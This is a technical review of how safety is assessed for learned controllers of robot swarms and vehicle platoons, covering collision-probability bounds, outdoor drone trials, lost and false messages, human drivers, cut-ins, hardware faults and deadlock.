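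Testers who do not know which situations are dangerous can use an optimiser to search for them. It simulates a run, measures how close the vehicles came to breaking the requirement, and changes the starting positions or the behaviour of other vehicles to make that margin smaller.

In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) compute margins of this kind for requirements in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about how quantities change over time. The margin is positive if a run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. They compare the worst margin with the average margin of the runs that broke the rule. If the worst is far lower, the policy has rare but severe failures, and they recommend studying those cases separately. They evaluate single robots from randomly varying runs and state that their method does not address coverage or rare events. A targeted search could use the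 same margins as its score.

Prebet and colleagues found crashes by starting simulations from states that a solver picked out, which shows how much a search can add to random runs. But a search that finds no crashes does not support the limit in the table, because that limit requires independent runs drawn from ordinary use.

### Calculating a collision probability from the training loss

Gadipudi and colleagues also try to derive a collision probability for the policy without its filter. A policy can come to rely on the filter it trains with. In their hardest setting, a standard reinforcement learning policy trained with a filter collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. Their own method learns only from the corrected actions, and also imitates the filter in artificial states close to a collision, which the filter otherwise keeps out of the training data. Adding this imitation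 reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 8% to 0% with three robots, and from 100% to 7% with sixteen.

The imitation loss measures how far the policy's actions differ from the filter's in the sampled states. For robots that adopt any commanded velocity at once, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that a small loss limits the violations of the barrier condition, and that these limit the probability of colliding with a given obstacle or robot at a given step:

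probability ≤ C · (mean of ν²) / (α·ρ)²

Here ν is how much faster the barrier function falls than the condition allows, α is the constant from that condition, and ρ is the safety margin in metres. C accounts for deployed robots meeting dangerous states more often than those states appear in the training samples.

For the policies with five robots and four obstacles, ν is typically 0.05 m/s, α is 3 per second, ρ is 7.5 cm for obstacles, and C is at most 0.83. The limit is then about 4% per step. Each step lasts 0.05 s, so the limits add up to more than 100% after 1.2 s, even for one obstacle. The robots collided in 0.7% of episodes. The formula is valid but too loose to be useful for a whole episode, and the value of C comes from simulated runs.

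The training loss is more useful for comparing policies, because those with a lower loss generally collided less. But it can't be used to predict how a policy will perform in a larger group. When the five-robot policies were run with sixteen robots, they collided in 16% of episodes, although their weights, and therefore their training loss, had not changed. For robots controlled by acceleration commands, the time step adds an error that can use up most of the safety margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests for these robots. The policies they flew on real drones commanded accelerations.

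### Eight drones outdoors

Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested a collision check on eight identical quadrotors in open air, with GPS, wind and low-power radios. Each drone repeats the following steps every half second:

1. It draws a box around its measured position and velocity, with allowances of 1.5 m and 1.5 m/s for measurement error.
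2. It extends the box to cover where its present motion could take it in the next 4 s.
3. It broadcasts the box to the other drones.
4. It compares its own box with those it receives. If two overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station clears it to continue.

The second step is a quick form of the forward analysis described earlier. The drone first computes one large box for the full 4 s, then repeats the calculation with shorter time steps to tighten the box, stopping after about 5 ms. In one example, the boxes of two drones overlapped after 1 ms of computing but not after 50 ms, so the first result was a false alarm.

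The check does not depend on the controller, so it would also work with a learned policy, but the study did not test one. The drawback is that the box only extends the drone's current motion and does not cover every command the controller might give next. A drone that accelerates from a hover at 2 m/s² travels 16 m in 4 s, while the allowances for measurement error cover only 7.5 m. If the next broadcast arrives, it corrects the box.

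The ground station forced conflicts by ordering all the drones to fly to the same point at the same height. The drones detected all 140 conflicts, on average 3.2 s before the collision would have happened, and none collided. If the conflicts were independent, the true failure rate could still be up to 2.1% per conflict, as in the table.

The conflicts were probably not all independent. The study comprised 140 flights of individual vehicles, 48 of them from six swarm flights with all eight drones. (The paper's list of contributions instead has "140 flights across 6 swarm deployments".) It is unclear whether each vehicle flight counted as one conflict. A single order sends every drone in the air towards the same point, so their conflicts share the same weather, radio conditions and software. If each swarm flight counts as one trial, six successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to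 39%. Phillips and colleagues also improved the software between two phases of flights, so the total combines results from different versions.

Even so, few studies test robot swarms outdoors. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on control, verification or task assignment for robot swarms, published over five years at four major conferences. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1% tested more than three aircraft outdoors.

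### Lost and late messages

The radio was the weakest part of the system. On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. Phillips and colleagues reason that the chance of missing five messages in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the chance of receiving at least one of the five is about 99%.

This calculation is valid only if losses are independent. Radio losses often come in bursts, for example while a drone is at the edge of radio range. If losing one message raises the chance of losing the next to 80%, the probability of losing all five is 0.4 × 0.8⁴, or 16%. Differences between links have a similar effect. If half the links deliver 90% of messages and the other half deliver 30%, the average is still 60%, but a weak link loses all five messages 17% of the time.

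Even if losses are independent, the probability that every link in the swarm delivers a warning is much lower than the 99% for a single link. Eight drones have 56 directed links, since each one listens to seven others, and the probability that all 56 deliver at least one of five messages is only about 56%. How much this matters depends on whether both drones in a pair have to brake. The probability that at least one drone in every pair gets a warning is 99.7%, but one braking drone may not prevent a collision if the other keeps flying towards it. Reaching 99% for all 56 links together would require ten messages, which take 4.5 s to send at the study's rate, longer than the 4 s that the boxes cover.

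Messages that arrive can also be late. The average delay was about 0.3 to 0.5 s, and the longest was 0.97 s in the first phase and 2.77 s in the second, despite the improved software.

Phillips and colleagues derive how often the drones should run the check so that five attempts fit in before a collision. Suppose a conflict first appears at the end of the horizon T, and the message about it arrives after a delay τ. That leaves T − τ seconds, which have to hold four more checking periods:

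checking period = (T − τ)/4

The plus sign in the published formula appears to be a mistake for a minus sign, because it would let a drone with a slower radio check less often. For a horizon of 4 s and a delay of 2.77 s, the corrected formula gives 0.31 s and the published one gives 1.69 s. The drones checked every 0.5 s, which is often enough for delays of up to 2 s, but in the second phase seven of the eight drones recorded a delay longer than 2 s at least once.

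Neither version leaves time to brake. At the study's top speed of 10 m/s, a drone that can brake at, say, 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so it has to start braking one second before it would otherwise hit a stationary drone. To leave that second with the longest delay, the checking period would have to be about 0.06 s. More frequent broadcasts would add traffic to the radio channel, which could increase delays and lost messages. A longer horizon would give more time, but it makes the boxes larger and causes more false alarms.

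Computing power is a much weaker constraint than the radio. Phillips and colleagues calculate that each drone's computer could check boxes from almost 4,000 drones. The slower overlap checks in the second phase reduce this to about 630 by the same formula, but the radio would fail with far fewer drones. All these figures describe accidental losses, and deliberate interference could be worse.

### A verified network with a real sensor

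Sensor faults can invalidate a proof about the trained network itself. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Case Study*, using a small racing car of the same type as those in the four-car platoon. They trained twelve networks to steer the car through a hallway with a right-angle turn, using 21 distance measurements from a laser scanner. A verifier proved that ten of the networks would keep the car at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds.

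They then tested each network in ten runs with the hallway as it was and ten with most of its reflective surfaces covered. The table gives the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

| Networks | Reflective surfaces covered | Hallway as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The proof assumed that every laser beam measures the true distance to a wall, but a beam that bounces off a shiny surface may never return to the scanner, which then registers open space. The assumption was nearly correct for the other beams, over 90% of which gave distances within 5 cm of the model's. Even so, one verified network crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway.

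Once the researchers knew about the fault, they could reproduce it in simulation by deleting five beams near the turn. The same network then stayed safe in only 24% of runs. However, they could not train a network that coped with the fault.

Networks that were harder to verify tended to be less safe in the unmodified hallway. The verifier splits the starting positions into small intervals, and uses smaller ones if its bounds are too loose. Networks that passed with intervals of 0.5 cm were safe in 52 of 70 runs, compared with 12 of 30 for those that needed 0.2 cm. The training algorithm may explain part of the difference, because all three networks that needed the smaller intervals were trained with the older of two algorithms.

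### Learned policies on several real robots

Hardware tests of learned group policies are still small. Gadipudi and colleagues made 18 flights with three or five palm-sized drones and no safety filter, and 17 of the flights ended without contact. The observed failure rate was 5.6%, but the true rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence.

In the failed flight, two drones collided in a gap in a tight row of obstacles. The policy's commands brought them together, so the collision was not caused by the drones following commands inaccurately. No other flight used that layout. The simulated episodes had placed obstacles at random, and the absence of collisions in them did not predict this failure.

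The conditions were also easier than in free flight. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, a laptop ran the policy, and the drones flew at no more than 0.375 m/s along each axis. The real obstacles had a radius of 16 cm, but the policy received a radius of 30 cm. In four flights, a drone's outline crossed into an obstacle's 30 cm radius. That would have counted as a collision in simulation, but it does not in the hardware results.

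The drones in *LEARN* did all their sensing and computing on board. *LEARN* reports "near zero collision rates" for up to six real drones but doesn't give the number of flights or collisions, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the collision rate. In simulation, cutting the message rate from 50 to 5 per second made no clear difference. This is plausible at the drones' typical speed of 0.5 m/s, because they move only 10 cm between messages at the lower rate. The result does not carry over to drones flying at 10 m/s, which would move 2 m between messages.

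*Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a failure that appeared only on hardware. Several drones carried a load together, using policies that imitated a planner that required them to stay at least 1 m apart. An early version worked well in simulation, but the real drones drifted steadily closer together. The researchers traced this mainly to noisy estimates of the load's position and orientation. Training had not included such noise. They switched to motion capture for the load and added random forces during training. After that, the drones never came closer than 0.8 m in real flights, still below the planner's minimum.

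In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a team of five drones and a team of three carried loads past each other without a collision. Each team treated the other as moving obstacles. This shows that the policy can handle such an encounter, but one experiment gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

Changing the training objective, like making the simulator more realistic, can narrow the gap between simulated and real performance. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compares drones trained to race an opponent with drones trained to make fast progress alone. The policies trained against an opponent transferred more reliably to real drones, although both kinds used the same simulator, random variations and hardware. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a simulator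 will predict the next policy's real performance as well as it predicted the last one's.

Matched trials measure the difference between simulated and field performance. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) tested a learned controller for a single boat in 210 simulated trials and the same 210 trials on the water, with the same 15 goals under each of 14 conditions. The controller reached every goal both in simulation and on the water under 11 conditions. Two of the other three involved a large mismatch between the real thrusters and their model, and the third had one missed approach on the water. For a platoon or swarm, testers could replay each field run in simulation with the recorded starting positions and message delays, then compare the smallest distance between vehicles in the two runs.

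## Faulty, hostile and unfamiliar members of the group

Most proofs about platoons and swarms assume that every vehicle runs the known policy, reports its state truthfully and stays in the group. Any of these assumptions can fail on a public road. A member can send false data or lose its brakes, a human driver can cut in, and the next car in line may run another manufacturer's software.

### False messages

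A false message is harder to handle than a late or lost one because it arrives on time and looks normal. It may come from an attacker or from a vehicle with a faulty sensor.

Even a safety filter can pass on an error in what another vehicle reports. *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (2025) describes a filter that limits each truck's acceleration. When a truck is closing on the one ahead, its limit depends partly on the command that the truck ahead is carrying out, which radar cannot measure. If both trucks are driving at about 25 m/s, and the filter's formula uses a minimum time gap of 0.5 s and a braking rate of 6 m/s², an error of 1 m/s² in the reported command shifts the follower's limit by about 0.9 m/s². If the truck ahead brakes at 6 m/s² but reports a command of zero, the limit is wrong by more than 5 m/s².

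*Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2017) tested falsified messages against several hand-written platoon controllers and found them vulnerable to very different degrees. Receivers could have detected these attacks fairly easily with plausibility checks, which compare a message with other evidence. For example, a radar that can detect speed differences above 0.5 m/s would take about 0.1 s to expose a car that brakes at 6 m/s² while reporting a constant speed. Smaller falsifications take longer to detect but do less harm in the meantime.

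After detecting a false message, a follower can fall back on its own sensors, as the 2017 study recommends. But a gap that is safe with radio may be too short without it. If the fallback lengthens the delay from 0.1 to 0.5 s, every gap has to grow by 10 m at 25 m/s. To open the gaps in ten seconds, each follower has to average 1 m/s less than the car ahead, so the tenth follower averages 10 m/s less than the leader. The safety guarantee does not hold until the gaps have opened. The whole platoon also has to agree on the switch, because otherwise vehicles with different controllers will be following one another.

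*Optimal Controller Realizations against False Data Injections in Cooperative Driving* (Huisman, Murguia and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to reduce the damage from false data without detecting the attack. A following vehicle can often calculate the same command from different measurements. For instance, it can get its speed relative to the vehicle ahead from radar, or by subtracting its own speed from the speed that vehicle sends by radio. These versions of the controller behave identically when all the data are correct, but false data affect only the versions that use them. Huisman and colleagues rewrite a hand-written controller in many equivalent forms, use reachability analysis to measure how far an attack could push the vehicles in each, and choose the combination of sensors that is least affected. In simulations, this made the platoon more robust.

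A trained network has no equations to rewrite in this way, but its designer can give it the radar value wherever radar measures a quantity that is also sent by radio. The two studies do not show how a learned policy would react to false messages. The policy for the six-vehicle platoon in the first section was trained with late and lost messages, which does not teach it to recognise false ones. The policy also uses messages from vehicles further back, so any member of the platoon could mislead it.

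### How many lying members a group can tolerate

Engineers call a group resilient for a given number F if its honest members still meet the requirement when up to F of each member's neighbours send arbitrary values. When the group should agree on a quantity, such as a shared speed, a common method is for each vehicle to discard the F highest of the values above its own and the F lowest of those below, then average the rest with its own value. A false value survives only if the vehicle has discarded an honest value at least as extreme, so false values cannot pull the average outside the range of the honest ones.

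The network also needs enough links for the honest members to reach agreement. A sufficient condition is (2F+1)-robustness, which requires that, for any two separate subgroups, at least one has a member with 2F+1 or more neighbours outside that subgroup. If every vehicle receives messages from all the others, five vehicles meet the condition for one lying member (F = 1), but four do not. Four vehicles can be split into two pairs, and each vehicle then has only two neighbours outside its pair instead of the required three.

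Robots with many links can still fail to agree if the links are in the wrong places. Suppose one cluster of four robots drives at 5 m/s and another cluster of four drives at 7 m/s, and every robot has links to the three others in its cluster and to one robot in the other. With F = 1, each robot discards the value from the other cluster as an outlier, so the clusters never agree on a speed, even though every robot reports its true speed. In a platoon where each car receives data only from the car ahead, there is no majority, so this method cannot tolerate even one member that sends false data.

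Voting also doesn't help much against collisions. The other members can outvote a false value for the common speed, but only the robot itself reports its position, unless others can measure it. To avoid hitting a neighbour that reports a false position, a vehicle has to measure that position itself.

Garg and colleagues name adversarial and non-cooperative members among the particular challenges of multi-robot control. The design of a learned policy can make it sensitive to such members. In GCBF+, the graph network described earlier, the weights on a robot's neighbours add up to one, and one neighbour can receive almost all the weight. A single false position could then determine most of the network's output.

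The one-step test by Dong and colleagues covers part of the problem because its solver gives the two networks every possible position of the other robots within the checked region. A successful check would therefore still hold if the other robots reported false positions within that region, provided that both honest robots received the same report. It would not rule out a collision with a robot that reports a false position, and no pair of moving robots has passed the test so far.

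### Human drivers in the platoon

A human driver doesn't follow a known policy, so researchers replace the driver with a model. Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, simulated five cars in one lane, with a learned policy controlling only the third. Each simulated driver has a desired speed that rises with the gap to the car ahead, from zero at 5 m to a maximum at 35 m. The driver's acceleration is 0.6 times the difference between desired and actual speed, plus 0.9 times the difference between the speed of the car ahead and the driver's own. The learned car does not know this formula. It estimates each driver's behaviour with a linear formula corrected by a small neural network.

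A safety filter then adjusts the policy's command, using the function

h = gap − 0.3 s · speed

for the learned car and for every car behind it. For the learned car itself, the filter must meet the barrier condition. For the human-driven cars, it may break the condition at a cost, because making room for the car behind can conflict with keeping a distance from the car ahead. The abstract promises a "system-level safety guarantee", but in the results Zhou and colleagues write that the filter improves the safety of the human-driven cars without guaranteeing it.

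In one test, a car ahead braked at 4 m/s² for 2.5 s. The learned car crashed without the filter but not with it. It also avoided a crash when it drove like the simulated humans, so the filter removed a danger that the learned policy had introduced. In other tests, a driver behind the learned car accelerated by mistake, and the learned car had to move forward to make room. The filter prevented a collision with or without the estimated driver model when that driver was directly behind the learned car, but only with the model when the driver was second behind.

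A wrong driver model therefore mainly affects the cars behind. The learned car's basic condition uses only measured distances and speeds. But a further condition, meant to ensure that the filter always has a solution, uses the estimated acceleration of the driver ahead. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian is not reacting to the car in front, so the estimate could be far off just when it matters. The simulated drivers also react immediately, unlike real drivers.

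Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control*, add a margin for errors in the driver model. Their platoon has two learned and five human-driven cars behind a lead vehicle. A network predicts the other cars' accelerations, and a method called conformal prediction sets the margin from the network's past errors. For example, with 999 recorded errors and an allowed failure rate of 1%, the margin is the 990th smallest error. The filter then uses this margin to tighten its conditions for the human-driven cars.

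The 1% applies to a single time step, not to a whole journey. If errors at different steps were independent, the chance that all predictions stayed within the margin for ten seconds, or 100 steps, would be 37%. The margin is also valid only if drivers behave as they did in the recordings. The recordings may well not include a tired driver who suddenly accelerates, which is the case the method is meant to handle.

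Compared with the unfiltered policy, the complete method let the platoon handle nearly twice the range of emergency braking and a nearly 70% wider range of sudden acceleration by a driver behind the learned cars. The contribution of cooperation between the two learned cars is less clear, because the text first reports that a version without cooperation avoided a collision and then that the same version caused one. The filter increased the average speed error in ordinary driving from 3.17 to 3.83 m/s.

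Both studies use information about the following cars, and the one with two learned cars explicitly assumes that human-driven cars report their state by radio, which few do today. *Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of mixed platoons at traffic lights, notes that a controller may be unable to observe followers without radio.

### When a car cuts in

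Neither of the two studies with human drivers simulates a car entering directly in front of one controlled by a learned policy, but their numbers can be used to work out what would happen. The cars drive at 15 m/s with gaps of 20 m. Suppose a 4.5 m car enters the middle of a gap, leaving 7.75 m between it and the car behind. The car behind can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, and the entering car can brake at 6 m/s².

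If the newcomer also drives at 15 m/s, the smallest safe gap is 11.3 m. If it enters at 10 m/s, the smallest safe gap is 21.7 m, which is more than the gap before the cut-in. In both cases the cut-in immediately breaks the guarantee, and no follower policy can prevent this. If the newcomer brakes fully at that moment, the follower hits it.

A good policy can only restore the gap quickly. If the follower brakes fully after the delay and the newcomer keeps its speed, the gap is safe again 0.7 s after the cut-in if they were travelling at the same speed at the cut-in, and 1.8 s after it if the newcomer was 5 m/s slower. The required gap shrinks as the follower slows down, so the actual gap doesn't have to reach 11.3 or 21.7 m.

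By contrast, the filter with the 0.3 s rule would classify both states as safe, because its h is 3.25 m after either cut-in. For the slower newcomer, however, its condition would require braking at 5.8 m/s² if the constant that limits how fast h may fall has its initial value of 1. This exceeds the 5 m/s² limit in the study with two learned cars, so the filter would have no solution even though h is positive.

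Longer gaps would leave enough room after a cut-in. In this example, if the newcomer enters in the middle of the gap, the gap would need to be 27 m for a newcomer at equal speed and 48 m for the slower one. But longer gaps also make cutting in easier. Gaps shorter than a car prevent cut-ins, although a driver who needs to reach an exit may then have to pass the whole platoon.

On rails, an operator can refuse entry until the gap is large enough. Barkai and colleagues give an example in which a pod enters at 3.5 m/s ahead of a platoon travelling at 7 m/s, and all pods brake at 4 m/s². The first follower needs a gap of at least 5.1 m to stop in time. Their proof for the whole platoon requires 10.5 m, because this follower must also never roll backwards. In the simulation, the pod entered 5.1 m ahead and immediately braked fully. A standard cooperative cruise controller let the gap fall below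 the required distance, while the new controller kept all the pods apart. The result is encouraging, but the proof for the whole platoon does not cover a gap this small.

### Vehicles from different manufacturers

Proofs that take every vehicle's network as input are impractical when the vehicles come from competing manufacturers. The method by Dong and colleagues needs the weights of both networks in a pair. Five manufacturers with one policy each would need proofs for 15 pairings, including pairs of the same make, and a software update by one manufacturer would invalidate five of those proofs. Learned certificates like those in GCBF+ have a similar problem because they assume neighbours run the same policy.

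The two-car rules described earlier avoid this by requiring only that the car ahead brakes no harder than a stated rate. Each manufacturer can then verify its own following car. The rules still depend on every manufacturer correctly stating its cars' maximum braking rate, including with new tyres on a dry road.

Hand-written controllers can also handle mixed platoons. Theodosis and colleagues analyse platoons in which every vehicle has its own gains, time gap and standstill distance. *Adaptive Control of Heterogeneous Platoons with Guaranteed Collision Avoidance* (2025) covers vehicles that respond differently and whose parameters may be unknown. Its controller adapts until each vehicle behaves like a member of a uniform reference platoon. A property called external positivity rules out collisions by keeping the distance to the vehicle ahead positive as long as that vehicle does not drive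 backwards.

### Joining, leaving and splitting

It is easier to verify that a car can leave a platoon safely than that one can join. When a car changes lanes to leave, the car behind it is still safely behind the car ahead, because the stopping relation of Loos and colleagues is transitive. A joining car forms two new pairs, one with the car ahead and one with the car behind, and both must satisfy the relation when it enters. When a platoon splits, one follower becomes a leader and may switch to a different controller, so the proof has to cover that controller and the switch.

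| Work | Changes of membership covered | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loos and colleagues | Cars merge in and out | Proof for hand-written rules |
| Barkai and colleagues | A pod enters ahead of a platoon in formation | Proof for a hand-written controller |
| Dong and colleagues | None | Proof about the networks |
| GCBF+ | Number of neighbours may change | Theorem, but no check of the trained network |
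| Zhou and colleagues, platoons with human drivers | None | Filter and simulations |

Formal models of joining and splitting often leave out the vehicles' motion. In *Towards Formal Analysis of Vehicle Platoons Using Actor Model*, Sharifi, Khosravi and colleagues criticise the work by Kamali and colleagues for this omission, since it assumed that the vehicles keep their distance. The model by Sharifi and colleagues includes the motion and varying message delays, but fixes the group at one leader and four followers. It checks the distance between the leader and a chosen follower, so a separate check would be needed to show that two neighbouring followers stay apart.

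The least flexible learned policies in the table are those for platoons with human drivers. The version with two learned cars needs a new policy whenever the number or position of the learned cars changes. Zhou and colleagues say this makes it hard to use in real traffic.

Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, trained policies specifically to join platoons. On their simulated two-lane highway, human-driven and automated cars share the outer lane, and the inner lane is reserved for platoons. Every half second, the policy chooses between changing lanes and one of five accelerations. It tries to move in behind the platoon's last car, and after the lane change a hand-written controller closes the gap.

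The best policy joined successfully in more than 97.5% of attempts at every traffic level and collided in less than 1%. Even a 0.5% collision rate would mean five collisions in every 1,000 attempts, which is far too many for real traffic. Another version replaced the penalty for risky moves in training with a filter that allowed a lane change only if the time to collision with the cars ahead and behind in the new lane was at least 2 s. In the heaviest traffic on the platoon lane, collisions fell to 0.0 to 0.1% of attempts, and the car abandoned about 3 to 5%.

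Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so it does not account for braking. Suppose a car joins at 23 m/s, 5 m ahead of another platoon travelling at 25 m/s. The time to collision is 2.5 s, and the filter permits the lane change. If the car then makes an emergency stop, the platoon behind needs a gap of 10.5 m to avoid hitting it, even if both brake at 6 m/s² and the platoon starts braking only 0.1 s after the car. The filter could check this braking gap instead, but the car would probably abandon more attempts. Yin and colleagues leave the exit from a platoon to future work.

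*Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) studies platoons that admit vehicles without radio. When joining was unrestricted, the platoons grew quickly and the risk that disturbances would spread rose sharply. Using reinforcement learning to adjust the platoons' structure reduced this spread in simulation. A proof that covers only a limited number of vehicles would need a rule that refuses any vehicles beyond that limit.

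### Failed brakes and sensors

When a car's brakes weaken, the gap ahead of it becomes too short. For a car travelling at 25 m/s with a delay of 0.1 s, behind a car that can brake at 6 m/s², the gap needed grows from 12.9 to 54.6 m if overheating reduces its braking rate from 5 to 3 m/s². The car behind gains room, because the faulty car now takes longer to stop. Only the faulty car can open the gap safely, so it has to detect the fault itself. Even a perfect policy will not slow the car down if it uses an outdated value for the braking rate.

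If the faulty car then hits the one ahead, the cars behind it are also at risk. A collision can slow a car much faster than its brakes can, which violates the assumption that protects the next follower. In the extreme case, the car stops almost instantly, and a follower that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 65 m to stop.

Groups that share the work of avoiding collisions depend even more on each member. In the earlier rail example, two robots 2 m apart with a closing speed of 2 m/s stop 1 m apart if both brake. If one robot's brakes fail and it keeps its speed, the other needs the full 2 m to match its velocity, and they collide. The certificate was valid, but it assumed that both robots would brake. A certificate that doesn't assume the neighbour will brake would have to allow twice the braking distance.

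Sensor faults spread through shared data. In the BH-CBF filter, every car plans with the positions the others broadcast and keeps a clearance of only 10 cm between predicted outlines. If one car broadcasts a position that is wrong by 1 m, every neighbour's calculation includes an error ten times the clearance. A follower that measures the gap with its own radar is not affected by another car's faulty positioning. But if its own radar fails, it may hit the car ahead, and the cars behind it then face the same sudden stop as after a brake failure.

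## Deadlock, shared faults and other failures of the whole group

A group of vehicles can fail even when every pair of them passes its safety check. If several robots stop forever in front of a doorway, none have collided, but none will arrive. If a swarm of eight splits into two groups of four that can no longer sense each other, the swarm has broken up even though every robot still keeps a safe distance from its neighbours. Aviation limits such problems by keeping conflicts small. Choi and colleagues point out that aircraft collision avoidance systems assume a conflict involves no more than two aircraft, and that earlier planning usually ensures this. Dense swarms often have no such planning.

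### How two safe robots block each other

Robots are deadlocked when they stop and never start again, and livelocked when they keep moving without making progress. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, studied deadlock under filters based on control barrier functions. They found that it occurs on the boundary of the safe set, where the pull towards the goal and the push of the filter cancel out. The complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots.

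Suppose two robots approach a crossing at right angles. Each follows a fixed path, has a target speed of 1 m/s and can change speed instantly. Their centres must stay at least 0.5 m apart. If s₁ and s₂ are their distances from the crossing, a suitable barrier function is h = s₁² + s₂² − 0.25. With α = 1 per second, h may decrease at a rate of at most αh, and each robot may contribute up to half of that rate. Robot 1 may therefore drive no faster than h/(4s₁), and robot 2 no faster than h/(4s₂).

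If both robots arrive together, they begin to slow down about 2.1 m before the crossing. From then on h shrinks exponentially, and the robots come to rest about 35 cm from the crossing. The collision proof still holds, but the robots stay there indefinitely because neither filter lets its robot advance and neither policy commands it to reverse.

The robots deadlock unless one is more than about 6 cm ahead when they start to slow down. While both filters are active, s₁² and s₂² fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant.

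A central computer that chooses both speeds together can break this deadlock. At the point where the separate filters stop both robots, it computes the safe pair of speeds closest to the desired 1 m/s. If robot 1 is 1 mm closer to the crossing, that pair moves robot 1 forward and robot 2 slightly back. The 1 mm lead then grows tenfold about every 0.8 s until robot 1 gets through. This method does not work for robots that cannot reverse.

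Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, found a similar contrast in random simulations. Policies that adjusted only their own vehicle's command made less progress than policies that included every vehicle's command in the calculation. But a decentralised policy that estimated the other vehicles' commands, and corrected the estimates from their observed behaviour, did as well as the central controller.

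### How often learned and filtered robots get stuck

Gouru, Lakkoju and colleagues (2024), in *LIVENET*, tested robots in tight spaces such as doorways. Over 50 runs, a controller with a safety filter never collided but deadlocked every time, whereas three learned controllers collided in every doorway run. LiveNet, their own learned controller, never collided or deadlocked. Its network proposes a command and sets how strictly to apply two barrier conditions, one for collisions and one for progress. If the runs are independent, LiveNet's failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). The all-or-nothing results suggest that the runs were very similar, in which case they are weaker evidence of safety.

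The graph-based certificates of GCBF+ do not prevent deadlock either. In *Foundation Models to the Rescue*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to also keep the robots within radio range of one another. Without further help, no robot reached its goal in any of 51 test environments. The researchers designed 20 of these to trap the robots, but the other 31 were mazes with randomly placed obstacles. The radio requirement makes deadlock worse because one stuck robot holds back all the others.

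One remedy is to have a language model choose a leader and a few waypoints when the group is stuck, while the learned controller continues to handle collision avoidance. The group counts as stuck if its average speed is low and the robots are, on average, still far from their goals. This test would miss a livelock in which the robots keep moving fast.

Published success rates can hide deadlocks, so Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, report both the share of robots that avoid collisions and the share that avoid collisions and reach their goals. The difference is an upper limit on the share that stay safe but get stuck, because some of those robots may only be slow. In one of their examples, GCBF+ stalled with a single robot in front of obstacles. They attribute this to a filter that considers only the next step and a goal-seeking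 controller that ignores obstacles. Their own policy learns to account for the cost of the whole journey, and it had higher rates on both measures with 256 and 1,024 simulated robots. These results are evidence that it deadlocks less often, but they don't prove that it never does.

Livelock also occurs in learned policies. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) describes robots on a grid that move back and forth between two positions. If a policy has no memory or randomness, a group that returns to an earlier state must repeat everything that followed. The remedy is to replace a robot's learned preference with a hand-written one when the robot returns to a position it occupied in the last few steps, typically fewer than three, but this check would not detect longer cycles.

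*Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also checks for robots that stop reaching their waypoints. A path planner then computes new routes for the few robots involved, and they follow these routes using the same learned policy. The researchers report that task completion rose from marginal to nearly universal. The planner's routes are collision-free only if the robots keep to the planned timing, and a learned policy does not guarantee that they will.

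### Methods with a proof of progress

The most general proof is for a hand-designed controller. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, let each robot follow a fixed path and adjust only its speed. The robots do not communicate. Each predicts when it and its neighbours will occupy the stretches where their paths come too close. If two of these periods overlap, the robot due to arrive first receives evidence in favour of speeding up, and the other receives evidence in favour of slowing down. A decision variable z, which is positive for speeding up and negative for slowing down, follows the equation

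τ · dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(u · evidence)

where τ and ρ are constants and u sets how strongly the robot responds. The term −ρz pulls the robot back towards indecision. But a robot that speeds up increases its lead, which strengthens the evidence for going first. Suppose a small z produces evidence of λz. Near zero, z then changes at a rate of (uλ − ρ)z/τ. With ρ = 1 and u = 0.5, any preference fades as long as λ is below 2, and even a tiny one grows if λ is above 2. Sinhmar and colleagues choose the parameters so that λ crosses the threshold when a conflict becomes urgent. The robots then can't remain undecided, as the two at the crossing did.

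A group of any finite size provably avoids collisions and clears all its conflicts in finite time if every robot runs this controller, speed changes alone can resolve the conflicts, and sensing and tracking errors are bounded. The proof does not cover head-on meetings, and it requires some small asymmetry between the robots, which noise would normally supply.

In 250 simulated runs with 4 to 32 robots, one method got every robot to its destination safely. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) had reported complete success for its own method at a doorway and an intersection. That method did best among the others tested on the same scenarios, but its success rate fell as the groups grew, so success in small tests is weak evidence of success with larger groups.

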